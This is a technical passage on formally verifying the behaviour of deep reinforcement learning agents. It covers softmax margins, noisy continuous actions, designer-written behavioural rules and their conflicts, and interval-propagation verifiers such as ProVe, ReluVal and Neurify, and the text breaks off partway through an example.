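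Adding $g$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^g$, so the probabilities don't change. Multiplying every score by 10 does change them, although the order stays the same. Two networks can therefore satisfy the same ranking properties but behave differently when they sample actions.

With two actions and a margin $m$ between them, the agent takes the worse one with probability

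$$\frac{1}{1 + e^m}.$$

At $m = 0.1$, the agent would take the worse action with probability 47.5%, even though a verifier would correctly report that it prefers the better one. This probability falls to 1% only when $m$ reaches $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

A sampled policy therefore needs a minimum margin or a limit on the probability. With two actions these are the same requirement, because the worse action has probability at most $p$ exactly when the margin is at least $\ln((1-p)/p)$. In the query for the simplified robot, where Y0 is the score for turning right and Y1 the score for turning left, only a constant changes:

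```
(assert (>= (+ Y0 4.6) Y1))
```

If no input in the box satisfies this, the robot turns right with a probability below 1% throughout the box.

If some permitted action always leads the forbidden one by at least $m$, the forbidden action's probability is at most $1/(1+e^m)$, however many actions there are. Guaranteeing a required action is harder because the probabilities of all the rival actions add up. If the required action leads each of $n-1$ rivals by at least $m$, the probability that the agent takes another action is at most $(n-1)/(e^m + n - 1)$.

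| Minimum margin | Forbidden action taken, at most | Command disobeyed with five actions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 78.4% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 35.1% |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

For prohibitions, the margin test can be stricter than necessary. If two permitted actions each score 3.9 higher than the forbidden one, the forbidden action has a probability of only about 1%, although neither margin reaches 4.6.

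The limit also has to account for how often the agent makes decisions. An agent with a 1% chance of taking a forbidden action at each decision has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 independent decisions.

Verifying the exact probabilities is harder. Zangooei and colleagues leave this open for their method because the softmax is neither linear nor piecewise linear. Bacci and Parker instead compute the lowest and highest value of each score over a region of states. Putting the highest score for one action and the lowest scores for all the others into the softmax gives an upper limit on that action's probability. (Their printed formula uses 1 minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score, which can give a limit below the true probability.) If the gap between the lower and upper limits is too wide, they split the region and repeat. In their experiments, they accepted gaps of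 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the task.

The right property depends on how the deployed agent picks its actions. Zangooei and colleagues report that agents in systems and networking, even those trained by sampling, usually take the most probable action once deployed, so an ordinary ranking property fits them. It is more dangerous to verify a policy as if it always took the most probable action when the deployed agent still samples, because the proof doesn't carry over. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), an earlier tool handled sampled policies this way. Pore and colleagues verify inequalities between scores but describe their agent as taking the highest-scoring action "with some stochasticity". If the deployed arm behaved that way, a proved inequality would not rule out an outward move at the edge of the workspace.

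### Continuous actions with noise

Agents with continuous actions often sample their actions too. The network typically outputs the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its action. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is either fixed or another output of the network.

A bound on the mean limits the average action at each input, but not the individual draws. Suppose a motor must not exceed 1 metre per second and $\sigma$ is 0.1. Even if a verifier proves that the mean never exceeds 1, the agent may break the limit on up to half its draws. To keep the probability of breaking it at or below 1%, the mean must be at most $1 - 2.33 \times 0.1 \approx 0.77$. If the network also outputs $\sigma$, the requirement becomes $\mu + 2.33\sigma \le 1$, which is still linear in the outputs. If it outputs the logarithm of $\sigma$ instead, the constraint is no longer linear.

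Zangooei and colleagues faced this problem with Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, if a verifier proved only that the mean is at least 0, Aurora could still lower the rate with a probability of up to 50%. Reducing that probability to 1% would require a mean of at least 1.16.

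They checked, among other things, that a slight improvement in network conditions doesn't turn an increase into a decrease, and counted a violation only when the mean went from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. By their formula, the agent would draw an increase followed by a decrease with a probability of at least 48% in such a case, although the paper gives about 40%. Proving that no such case exists rules out large reversals of the mean, but not reversals by chance. If the mean is 0 in both situations, the agent still draws an increase and then a decrease with probability 25%.

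When an agent samples its action from a normal distribution, a bound on the mean cannot reduce the probability of breaking a limit to zero, because the distribution is unbounded. The bound on the mean does bound the action if the deployed agent uses the mean as its action. If the agent keeps sampling, a hard limit requires clipping each sample to the permitted range, which enforces the limit whatever the network outputs.

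## In what sense is the required behaviour rational, and where do the rules come from?

Corsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that behavioural properties ensure "rational decisions", and they explained the phrase by example. Their examples suggest the following argument. A designer considers a set of situations, such as all those with an obstacle close on the right and free space elsewhere, and judges that turning left is better than turning right in every one. A sensible agent gives better actions higher scores, so an agent that doesn't score left above right throughout the set has something wrong with it.

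"Rational" here means that the agent prefers the action that the designer considers better. A verifier checks only whether the scores are in the required order. It can't check whether the designer is right, because neither the network nor the query contains anything about what happens after the turn. If the designer is wrong about part of the input set, a proof guarantees that the agent makes the same mistake there.

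### Two other meanings of "rational"

In reinforcement learning, a more natural test of rationality is whether the agent maximises its expected return, the average total of discounted rewards that its policy collects. Maximising return can conflict with the designer's rules. In their 2023 paper on task-level properties, Marchesini and colleagues trained robots in simulated rooms where the laser detects some obstacles that don't block the robot. A robot can earn more reward by driving straight through one of these obstacles, which breaks the rule against driving forward at an obstacle.

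An agent can obey the rules without earning a high return. Corsi and colleagues found that agents complied surprisingly often early in training. They attribute this to the agents' tendency to stay still or move around the same point before they had learned the task.

Decision theorists also call preferences rational when they are consistent. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Any network that scores its actions meets this condition at every input, even one that always steers a robot into walls, because numerical scores are always ordered this way. Consistency between inputs is a stricter requirement, since a network can rank left above right at one input and right above left at a nearly identical one. A proof that a network prefers one action to another throughout a set of inputs rules out such reversals within the set, but only because the property being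 proved fixes the order in advance. Reversals can still occur outside the set.

### The case for broad rules

Corsi and colleagues relied on the designer's judgement because writing the narrow requirements that suited existing verifiers takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and forcing an agent to meet them may make its policy worse. Zangooei and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Supervised learning has labelled data that give the expected output for many inputs, but reinforcement learning doesn't, because the agent has to discover the best action by training. A designer who doesn't know the best action may still know that turning towards a nearby wall is a bad one.

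Broad rules also cover far more inputs than local robustness checks do. If a robot has twelve inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, a rule that applies whenever one distance is at most 0.07, whatever the other inputs are, covers 7% of the input space. A local robustness check that lets every input move by up to 0.05 in either direction covers one trillionth ($0.1^{12}$) of the space.

Zangooei and colleagues get their rules from relationships that experts already know. For example, a sender should not speed up when a network loses more data. The expert chooses an input, the direction in which the action should respond, and a tolerance, so that the rule doesn't forbid small, harmless fluctuations.

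### Exceptions, gaps and useless agents

The argument for rationality requires one action to be better in *every* situation in the set, which is hard to guarantee with broad rules. The two rules that Corsi and colleagues tested on ACAS forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left, and turning right when one is close on the right. Their wording doesn't mention the intruder's heading. If an intruder on the left is crossing to the right ahead of the aircraft, a left turn may take the aircraft safely behind it, while a right turn may keep the two close together.

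Corsi's doctoral thesis, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), accepts that such exceptions exist. It distinguishes soft constraints, which an agent may sometimes ignore, from hard constraints, which it must always respect. In a motor race, following the ideal line is a soft constraint, because a driver may leave it to overtake or in heavy rain, while avoiding obstacles is a hard one. The 2021 paper calls its behavioural rules soft constraints, and the thesis adds that complete compliance with the two ACAS rules is "not an objective", because a dangerous decision can sometimes lead to a better outcome later. This position is reasonable, but it weakens the claim about rational decisions, because the violation rate then includes some good choices as well as errors.

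The thesis also qualifies the claim that these rules need little prior knowledge. Corsi writes that rules about a single decision account only for its immediate consequences, so users need a lot of prior knowledge to anticipate later ones. Both claims can be true, because writing "never turn towards a close obstacle" takes little knowledge, but establishing that the rule is right in every situation it covers takes much more.

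Rules also leave some inputs unconstrained. Suppose a robot has three rules, for obstacles on the left, on the right and ahead, and each applies up to a distance of 0.07. Together they cover $1 - 0.93^3$, or 19.6%, of the input space, and they allow any behaviour in the remaining 80.4%.

A useless agent can also satisfy a list of rules. Besides the two rules against turning towards a close obstacle, the 2021 paper has a third that requires the TurtleBot3 to go straight if the target is in front and the robot detects no obstacle. A network that outputs "go straight" for every input satisfies all three. Because this robot moves at constant speed, it would drive into the first wall in its path. Marchesini and colleagues included a rule against driving forward with an obstacle in front, which this network would break. But if a robot can stand still, a network that always keeps it still satisfies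 every rule that only forbids movements.

To exclude such agents, designers need to require progress or measure performance separately. Corsi did both in his thesis. He kept only agents that reached the target in at least 96% of their training runs, then checked whether they could turn on the spot forever.

### From a sentence to numbers

In the simplified robot's rule, "close" means at most 0.07 metres, the shortest distance at which the robot can still turn away in time at top speed. Corsi and colleagues only assume that the designers have measured this distance. The upper limit of 1 for the other directions is the top of the sensor scale. Marchesini and colleagues measured such a distance for their robot with an obstacle in front, and got 0.05 on their scale. They left the inputs for the target's position at their full range so that the rule applies wherever the target is.

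This distance is too short a limit for the rule when the robot is moving at top speed. If 0.07 metres is the shortest distance at which turning away still works, a robot at that speed that is any closer will hit the obstacle even if it obeys the rule. Suppose the robot can get 2 centimetres closer between decisions. At 8 centimetres the rule doesn't apply, so the robot may turn towards the obstacle. At the next decision it is 6 centimetres away, and the turn the rule now requires comes too late. To prevent this, the limit would have to be 9 centimetres. A limit of 7 centimetres still makes sense for a slower robot, but it doesn't protect against the worst case on which it is based.

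The limit also affects how compliant a network appears to be. For example, a network that turns left when the distance on the right is at most 0.06, and right otherwise, never breaks the rule if "close" means up to 0.06. With a limit of 0.07, it breaks the rule on 14% of the rule's input set, and with a limit of 0.10, on 40%. At a limit of 1, the rule covers every input and becomes "never turn right".

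The distance a limit represents also depends on the sensor's scale. If a reading of 1 meant 3.5 metres instead of 1 metre, a limit of 0.07 would mean 24.5 centimetres, and a limit of 7 centimetres would be written as 0.02. A limit can also be below the sensor's range. If the sensor never reports less than 10 centimetres, a rule for distances up to 7 centimetres covers only inputs that the robot will never receive, so proving it shows nothing about the robot's actual choices.

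The designer also has to choose limits for the other inputs, with little guidance from the sentence. Marchesini and colleagues write "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward" and leave all the other distances unrestricted, so the rule covers 5% of the input space. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives a similar rule for a robot with five distance readings. It restricts each reading to a range of 0.05, with the two sides almost completely clear and the diagonals nearly blocked, so the rule covers only about one part in 3.2 million. Proving it would show very little about what the robot does in front of other obstacles.

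A robot's shape and movements also affect the rules. The robot in Corsi's thesis turns on the spot, so only driving forward can cause a collision, and it needs no rules against turning towards an obstacle. But its body is wider than its front laser beam, so it can hit an obstacle that this beam misses. Corsi therefore needed three rules for obstacles ahead, one for the front beam and one each for the beams 30 degrees to the left and right.

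### When rules conflict

A robot that can only turn left, turn right or go straight has three rules, one for each action. Each rule forbids its action when an obstacle lies within 0.07 in that direction (distances are scaled from 0 to 1), whatever the other two distances are. When all three distances are 0.07 or less, the rules forbid every action, so no policy can comply.

This puts a lower limit on the violation rates. The three distances are all small in $0.07^3$ of the input space, and at each of those inputs the agent breaks at least one rule. Each rule applies to 0.07 of the input space, so its violation rate is the volume where it fails divided by 0.07. The three rates therefore satisfy

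$$v_{\text{left}} + v_{\text{right}} + v_{\text{straight}} \;\ge\; \frac{0.07^3}{0.07} = 0.07^2 = 0.49\%.$$

A very simple network reaches this limit. It scores each action by the free distance in that direction, so the robot always moves in the direction with the most room. It breaks a rule only when all three directions are blocked, so each rule has a violation rate of about 0.16%. A designer who insisted on zero violations would reject this network, even though no other network could do better.

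Adding an action that the rules don't forbid can remove the conflict. Marchesini and colleagues use three rules of this form, but they say their robots can stand still, which none of the rules forbids.

The 2021 example avoids the conflict by requiring the other directions to be clear. If all three rules include this condition, no two of them apply at once, but they no longer cover the 1.4% of the input space where two or three obstacles are close, which includes corners and dead ends. Corsi's thesis words the condition more carefully, saying that the robot must not drive into an obstacle if at least one other direction is free. Applied to all three rules, this would exclude only the 0.03% of the input space where every direction is blocked. However, the input boxes he gives the verifier cover only cases where all the other directions are free.

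Designers can look for conflicts between rules before they train a network. Prohibitions conflict when they together forbid every action at the same input. Each rule applies within a box of inputs, and two boxes overlap if their ranges overlap for every input variable. If every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group has a point in common, so designers can check whether a group of rules shares an input by comparing the rules in pairs.

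If a conflict is unavoidable, the agent can still be required to break the rules as little as possible. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for training agents to do this when a specification cannot be satisfied.

### Collecting rules from collisions

Hand-written rules miss many dangerous situations. Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of their rules applied each time a robot in training reached an unsafe state. The average was below one, so some of these states fell under no rule. They therefore generated an extra rule after each unsafe event, which covers a box of fixed size around the state and forbids the action the robot took. They kept the hand-written rules because a generated rule forbids only one action, and in some states several are dangerous.

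Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli developed this into a method called CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties. After a collision, CROP uses the robot's previous observation and last action to build a small box that extends slightly below each observed value, and writes a rule that forbids the action in that box. It then merges this rule with similar rules against the same action. The merged box runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit for each input.

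Two rules count as different if, for at least one input, one of their ranges lies in a danger zone, such as 0 to 0.09, and the two ranges are more than 0.1 apart. This separates a collision with an obstacle straight ahead from one where another obstacle was also close on the left. During training, CROP samples 10,000 points from the input ranges the rules cover, estimates how often the network would choose a forbidden action, and subtracts this estimate from the reward.

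Merging can extend a rule well beyond the robot's experience. Suppose that in one collision the distance ahead was between 0 and 0.05 and the distance on the right was between 0.30 and 0.35. In another, the ranges were 0.02 to 0.07 and 0.85 to 0.90. CROP would treat the two rules as similar, and the merged rule would cover 0 to 0.07 ahead and 0.30 to 0.90 on the right. About 88% of that area belongs to neither original box. Here the extension is sensible, because driving into an obstacle ahead is a bad idea whatever lies 60 centimetres to the right, but CROP has no way to check whether an extension is sensible.

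CROP also always attributes a collision to the last action, even if an earlier decision caused it by bringing the robot too close to escape. If a moving obstacle hits a robot that is standing still, CROP produces a rule against standing still. The method aims to replace hand-written rules, but somebody still has to choose the danger zone.

Marzari and colleagues compared CROP with three other ways of training a simulated robot, using ten runs of each. They then used a formal verifier to measure how often the trained networks broke five hand-written rules. The table gives the sum of the five violation rates, in per cent.

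| Training method | Moving obstacles | Fixed obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only | 2.17 | 2.58 |
| Limit on the number of collisions | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| Penalty based on hand-written rules | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Penalty based on collected rules (CROP) | 1.66 | 1.74 |

CROP has the lowest totals, but its lead over hand-written rules is small. The standard deviations for individual rules are between 0.07 and 0.2, so chance could explain the difference. The agents trained with hand-written rules also did slightly better on the plain left and right rules in both environments.

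In a new environment, the average collision cost was 1.8 for CROP and 84.9 for hand-written rules. So large a gap is hard to reconcile with the similar violation rates, especially since a simple penalty for collisions achieved 2.4. When Marzari and colleagues discuss the safety results there, they compare CROP only with the collision penalty and the collision limit. This leaves the 84.9 unexplained, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

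The rules CROP collects are better understood as a training signal than as a specification that people could inspect or prove. CROP deletes them at the start of every episode because their number would otherwise grow too large, and the final check relies on rules that people wrote.

### Rules from demonstrations and ordinary language

Other researchers try to produce specifications that people can read. Manganaris and colleagues review specification mining, which derives formal requirements from past behaviour, such as demonstrations of a task, or from informal descriptions, such as sentences in ordinary language. In a method that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, a program translates sentences into automata, simple machines that track progress through a task, and then restricts a robot's plans to sequences of actions that the automata accept.

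The survey reports no success rates for these methods. It notes that researchers have tested most policies trained with mined specifications only in very simple environments, though the most recent work extends to two-dimensional navigation, simulated locomotion and driving. The mined specifications are also mostly requirements on sequences of events, such as visiting one room before another. To turn such a requirement into a required order of action scores, a designer would still have to decide which actions it forbids in which situations and choose a number for words like "close".

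## Why can separate output bounds fail to settle which action wins?

Once a rule is stated in numbers, a verifier has to compare the actions' scores over a whole box of inputs. It can do this by computing a range for each score that contains every value the score can take in the box, and comparing the ranges. This proves a preference only if the ranges don't overlap, and they may overlap even when one action wins at every input. ProVe, Corsi and colleagues' verifier for behavioural properties, cuts the box into pieces small enough for the ranges to separate.

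### Interval propagation

Interval propagation uses the lower and upper limits of each input to calculate limits for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes $2p - 3q + 1$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 2 and $q$ between 1 and 4. Because $q$ has a negative weight, the result is smallest when $p$ is smallest and $q$ is largest, so the lower limit is $2 \cdot 0 - 3 \cdot 4 + 1 = -11$. The largest $p$ and smallest $q$ give the upper limit, $2 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 1 + 1 = 2$.

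The same reasoning works for a whole layer with weight matrix $W$ and constants $B$. Let $W_+$ be the matrix with every negative weight replaced by 0, and $W_-$ the matrix with every positive weight replaced by 0. If the incoming values lie between $l$ and $u$, the layer's values before activation lie between

$$l' = W_+\, l + W_-\, u + B \qquad \text{and} \qquad u' = W_+\, u + W_-\, l + B.$$

A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits, which changes the range from −11 to 2 into 0 to 2. This works for any activation function that never decreases. Corsi and colleagues consider this an advantage over more elaborate methods, which they say need piecewise linear functions.

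Bounding a box takes about as much computation as evaluating the network a few times, however large the box is. The method is sound because the computed range contains the true one, provided that rounding doesn't shrink it. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The paper leaves two ACAS Xu networks out of one comparison because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

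### Bounds that are too loose

The computed range can be much wider than the true one. In ReluVal's introductory example, a small network steers an aircraft using the distance $x$ to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach $y$, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. The first unit ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so interval propagation puts the output between $11 - 11 = 0$ and $27 - 5 = 22$.

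The output equals $x + 2y$, which stays between 6 and 16. To reach 22, the first unit would have to output 27, which requires $x = 6$ and $y = 5$, and the second would have to output 5 at the same time, which requires $x = 4$ and $y = 1$. Interval propagation treats the two hidden values as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. If the rule is that the output must not exceed 20, the network satisfies it, but the computed range can't prove it.

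ReluVal reduces this error by carrying expressions such as $2x + 3y$ through the network instead of only numerical limits. In the example, it subtracts one expression from the other and gets the exact range. But when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, no single linear expression describes the output, and ReluVal falls back on numerical limits. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced a successor, Neurify, which keeps part of the expression by enclosing such a ReLU between two parallel lines. The paper reports that this removed on average about 60% more of the overestimate than ReluVal's method. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that Neurify's range at a single ReLU isn't always narrower than ReluVal's, because the lower line drops below 0, which a ReLU's output never does.

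Even these tighter bounds can be very loose on a large input box. In an example from Corsi and colleagues' 2020 preprint, an output varied by about 0.0091 across ten million points sampled from the full input range. Neurify's upper and lower bounds on that output were 11 apart, more than a thousand times the sampled variation.

### Exact bounds that still overlap

Even exact bounds on each score can fail to settle which action wins. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and scores turning left as $2x + 0.5$ and turning right as $2x$. Left always wins by 0.5, but the left score ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and the right score from 0 to 2, so the ranges overlap between 0.5 and 2.

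The ranges show which values each score can take, but not which values occur together. They therefore don't rule out left scoring 0.5 while right scores 2, which never happens because left scores 0.5 only at $x = 0$ and right scores 2 only at $x = 1$.

In ReluVal's example, the verifier loses the same kind of information inside the network, where a better bounding method can recover it. In the left-or-right example, both ranges are already exact, and the verifier loses the information only when it compares them. Corsi and colleagues make this point against earlier interval-based tools. A verifier can also avoid the problem by bounding the margin directly, which here is 0.5 everywhere. Neurify compared the scores of image classes this way in 2018.

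### Cutting the box into pieces

ProVe keeps the separate ranges but computes them on smaller boxes. On a piece of the input that runs from $p$ to $p + w$, left scores at least $2p + 0.5$ and right at most $2p + 2w$. The ranges separate when

$$2p + 0.5 > 2p + 2w, \quad \text{that is, when } w < 0.25.$$

When each piece is exactly 0.25 wide, the output ranges touch, which isn't enough to prove a strict preference. Cutting the input range into five equal pieces, each 0.2 wide, is enough to prove that left wins everywhere. A program that can only cut pieces in half goes from widths of 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, so it needs eight pieces.

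The verifier has to compare the two actions within each piece. If it first joined the five ranges for left and the five for right, it would get 0.5 to 2.5 and 0 to 2 again. In their paper on the autonomous boat, Marchesini and colleagues present checking each piece separately as their change to Neurify, which they say joins the ranges. ReluVal had already checked pieces independently and in parallel, so the idea was not new.

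Cutting also tightens loose bounds. In ReluVal's steering example, cutting the range of $y$ at 3 gives outputs between 2 and 16 on one half and between 6 and 20 on the other, so neither half exceeds the limit of 20. More generally, Wang and colleagues show that if every input is cut into $N$ equal parts, the overestimate is at most

$$\frac{2Lw}{N},$$

where $w$ is the width of the original box and $L$ is a constant of the network that limits how fast the computed range grows with the width of the box. Doubling $N$ therefore halves this limit. (Their printed formula joins the ranges of only $N$ boxes, the ones along the diagonal. Covering the whole box takes $N^d$ boxes when there are $d$ inputs.)

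Cutting a closed box into small enough pieces will therefore always prove a true preference, at least in exact arithmetic. The scores are continuous, so if the preferred action scores higher everywhere on the box, there is a smallest margin between the scores, and it is above 0. On each piece, the two score ranges separate by the time their combined width falls below that margin.

The difficulty with splitting is the number of pieces it can require. Suppose the network has five inputs, each between 0 and 1. The score for right is twice the sum of the inputs, and the score for left is 0.5 higher, so left still wins everywhere. On a box with sides of width $w$, each score varies by $2 \cdot 5 \cdot w = 10w$, so $w$ must now be below 0.05 for the ranges to separate. Dividing each side into 20 equal pieces leaves the ranges touching. Dividing each side into 21 separates them, but the verifier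 then has to check $21^5$ boxes, or about 4.1 million. If it can only halve one side at a time, it needs at least 23 rounds and about 8.4 million boxes, and the ranges don't separate on any box before the last round.

With twelve inputs, as on the TurtleBot3, the same pair of scores would need 49 pieces per side, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ boxes. Images have too many inputs to cut each one even once. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would give about $10^{236}$ boxes. ReluVal timed out on networks that read such images when each pixel could vary by more than a small amount.

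Real networks can be easier than this example, in which all inputs matter equally and the margin is small everywhere. If one action leads by a wide margin over most of the box, the verifier can settle most of it in large pieces. If the scores depend mainly on two inputs, it can cut only those two. ReluVal estimates how strongly each input affects the output, multiplies this by the width of the input's range, and cuts the input with the largest result. On average this reduced the number of successive cuts by only about 11%, but it reduced the running time by up to 96%, since each extra cut can double the number of boxes. In their preprint, Corsi and colleagues tried the simpler rule of always cutting the widest side first and found no significant improvement over choosing a side at random.

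### How ProVe works

ProVe takes a trained network, an input box, a property and a precision limit $\varepsilon$. For a preference for action $j$ over action $i$, it repeats four steps:

1. Cut every remaining box in two along one input.
2. Use interval propagation to compute a range for every score on each new box.
3. Label a box *proved* if the lowest possible score of $j$ is above the highest possible score of $i$, *violated* if the highest possible score of $j$ is below the lowest possible score of $i$, and *undecided* if the ranges overlap.
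4. Remove the proved and violated boxes, and start again with the undecided ones.

When the property forbids an action, a box is proved if some permitted action's range lies entirely above the forbidden action's range, and violated if the forbidden action's range lies above all the others.

Suppose left always scores 0.6, right scores $x$, and the rule is that left must outscore right for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The rule fails from $x = 0.6$ upwards. With exact halving, the first four rounds go as follows:

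| Round | Proved | Violated | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | none | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | none | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | none | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.5625 | none | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

A verifier that only had to check whether the rule holds could stop in round 2, because any input between 0.75 and 1 is a counterexample. ProVe continues because it also measures how much of the box violates the rule. In this example, one undecided box remains after every round, because the two scores are equal at $x = 0.6$ and repeated halving never puts an edge exactly there.

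### Matrices and graphics processors

The number of boxes can double with every round, so the cutting itself has to be fast. ProVe stores all the boxes in one matrix, with one row per box and two columns per input, for the lower and upper limits. To cut every box along the same input, it multiplies this matrix by a second one. For a single input with limits $a$ and $b$, the multiplication is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 - \varepsilon & 0.5 + \varepsilon & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & \tfrac{a+b}{2} - \varepsilon b & \tfrac{a+b}{2} + \varepsilon b & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

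The first two numbers of the result are the limits of one half, and the last two are the limits of the other. ProVe then splits each row into two, one for each half.

Corsi and colleagues include $\varepsilon$ in this matrix to stop the cutting from going on forever, but the matrix as printed leaves a gap in the middle. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the halves run from 0 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 1, so ProVe would never check the inputs in between. For the TurtleBot3, they set $\varepsilon$ to the precision of the laser sensor. The gap still matters there, because a sensor that measures in steps of 0.01 can return exactly 0.50, which lies in neither half. A safer design would cut exactly at the midpoint and stop when a side becomes narrower than $\varepsilon$.

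No box depends on the result of another, so ProVe can propagate many at once on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip designed to do the same arithmetic on large amounts of data in parallel. It loads the boxes in batches when they don't all fit into the GPU's memory. Storage can still run out. With twelve inputs, each box takes 24 numbers, so a billion undecided boxes would fill about 96 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the desktop computer that Corsi and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes.

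ProVe uses plain interval propagation partly because its designers considered the expression-based methods of ReluVal and Neurify hard to run in parallel. Plain ranges are looser, so ProVe needs more boxes, but it can check them faster. Wang and colleagues, however, described ReluVal as highly parallelisable and ran it on many processor threads. They noted that some parts of the box need far more cuts than others, which leaves most threads idle while a few finish. They solved this by moving work from busy threads to idle ones.

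### What undecided boxes mean

If ProVe labels every box as proved, and the boxes cover the whole input set, the property holds. If it finds one violated box, the property is false. If it finds no violated boxes but some are still undecided when it reaches the precision limit, the correct verdict is "unknown". The precision limit guarantees that ProVe stops, but makes it incomplete.

Corsi and colleagues write that the property is proved if the measured violation rate is 0. But they define this rate to include only boxes in which every possible output breaks the rule, so it can be 0 with any number of boxes undecided. Their printed algorithm has no step for boxes that remain undecided at the limit. Counting these boxes as violated would prevent false proofs, but it could make a compliant network look faulty. Reporting the undecided share separately is more informative.

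A verifier can sometimes settle an undecided box by testing a single input. ReluVal evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box, and if the rule fails there, it has found a counterexample even though the ranges overlap. In the example with left at 0.6, the first undecided box runs from 0.5 to 1. Right wins at its midpoint, 0.75, so this test would refute the rule one round earlier. The test doesn't help if left scores $x$ and right always scores 0, because the only violation on the box from 0 to 1 is the tie at $x = 0$. However many times the box is split, the leftmost piece stays undecided and its midpoint obeys the rule.

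Wherever a network's preference changes inside the box, undecided boxes collect along the boundary between the two choices. With one input, the boundary is a point, and a single undecided box surrounds it. With twelve inputs, the boundary is an eleven-dimensional surface, so halving every side of the boxes roughly halves the undecided share of the volume but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Finding one counterexample therefore usually takes much less computation than mapping the whole region where a rule fails.

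### ProVe against Neurify

Corsi and colleagues timed ProVe and Neurify on fifteen ACAS Xu properties, the ten from the Reluplex paper and five that the ReluVal paper added. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, about 22 times as long. The table shows some of the results in seconds, next to the times Wang and colleagues published for Neurify in 2018.

| Property | ProVe | Neurify (Corsi and colleagues) | Neurify (Wang and colleagues) |
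|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 1,037 | 459 |
| 2 | 340 | 19,352 | 16,492 |
| 4 | 132 | 114 | 55 |
| 7 | 65 | 1,279 | 564 |
| 9 | 43 | 644 | 921 |
| 11 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 8 | 1,137 | 92 |
| All fifteen | 1,163 | 25,527 | 19,301 |

Property 2 accounts for three quarters of Neurify's total time, so it strongly affects the overall speed ratio. Without it, ProVe is about 7.5 times as fast as Neurify, and on the median property it is about 4 times as fast. ProVe was slower on properties 4, 6, 11 and 12, though only marginally on 12. Corsi and colleagues explain that ProVe must first load all the data into the GPU's memory, which takes a large part of the time when a property is easy.

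The table in their paper also contains at least one probable misprint. It gives Neurify 1,136.55 seconds for property 15 but lists ProVe as only 16.61 times as fast, which would fit 136.55 seconds. Wang and colleagues published a time of 92 seconds, which also makes the lower number more plausible. With that correction, ProVe's advantage falls to about 6 times when property 2 is excluded. Against Wang and colleagues' published times, it is about 3.4 times, and Neurify is faster on five properties. Those times come from a different machine, so they are only a rough check.

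It is hard to tell how much of ProVe's gain over Neurify comes from the algorithm, because the two tools ran on different hardware. Corsi and colleagues ran ProVe on a desktop computer with an Nvidia 2070 GPU, while Neurify runs on CPUs, and Wang and colleagues used eight cores. The comparison shows that plain intervals with a GPU could beat tighter bounds without one on networks with five inputs, but not which method would win if both used a GPU.

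The timings are now mainly of historical interest. Reluplex timed out on Property 7 after 24 hours in 2017. ReluVal took about two and a half hours in 2018, and later that year Neurify took nine minutes. ProVe took about one minute in 2021. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2024) write in *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation* that verifiers can now settle several safety properties in a fraction of a second.

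Farinelli, one of ProVe's designers, has also moved from its plain intervals to tighter bounds. He and his co-authors describe a method that measures the full extent of a violation by running Neurify's bounds on a GPU. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) had already presented this approach. With tighter bounds, the verifier can settle larger boxes, so it needs fewer cuts. According to Marzari and colleagues, exact measurement without such improvements becomes unmanageable even for moderately small networks with five inputs.

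## How do general-purpose verifiers settle it, and for how large a network?

ProVe computes a range for each score and cuts the input box into smaller boxes until the ranges no longer overlap. Most other verifiers bound the margin between the two scores directly. Bounding the margin usually takes far fewer cuts, and some methods need none.

### Subtracting before propagating

Consider a network with one input $x$, between −4 and 4, and two hidden ReLUs:

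$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2),$$
$$f_{\text{left}} = 3h_1 + h_2 + 1.5, \qquad f_{\text{right}} = 2h_1 + 2h_2.$$

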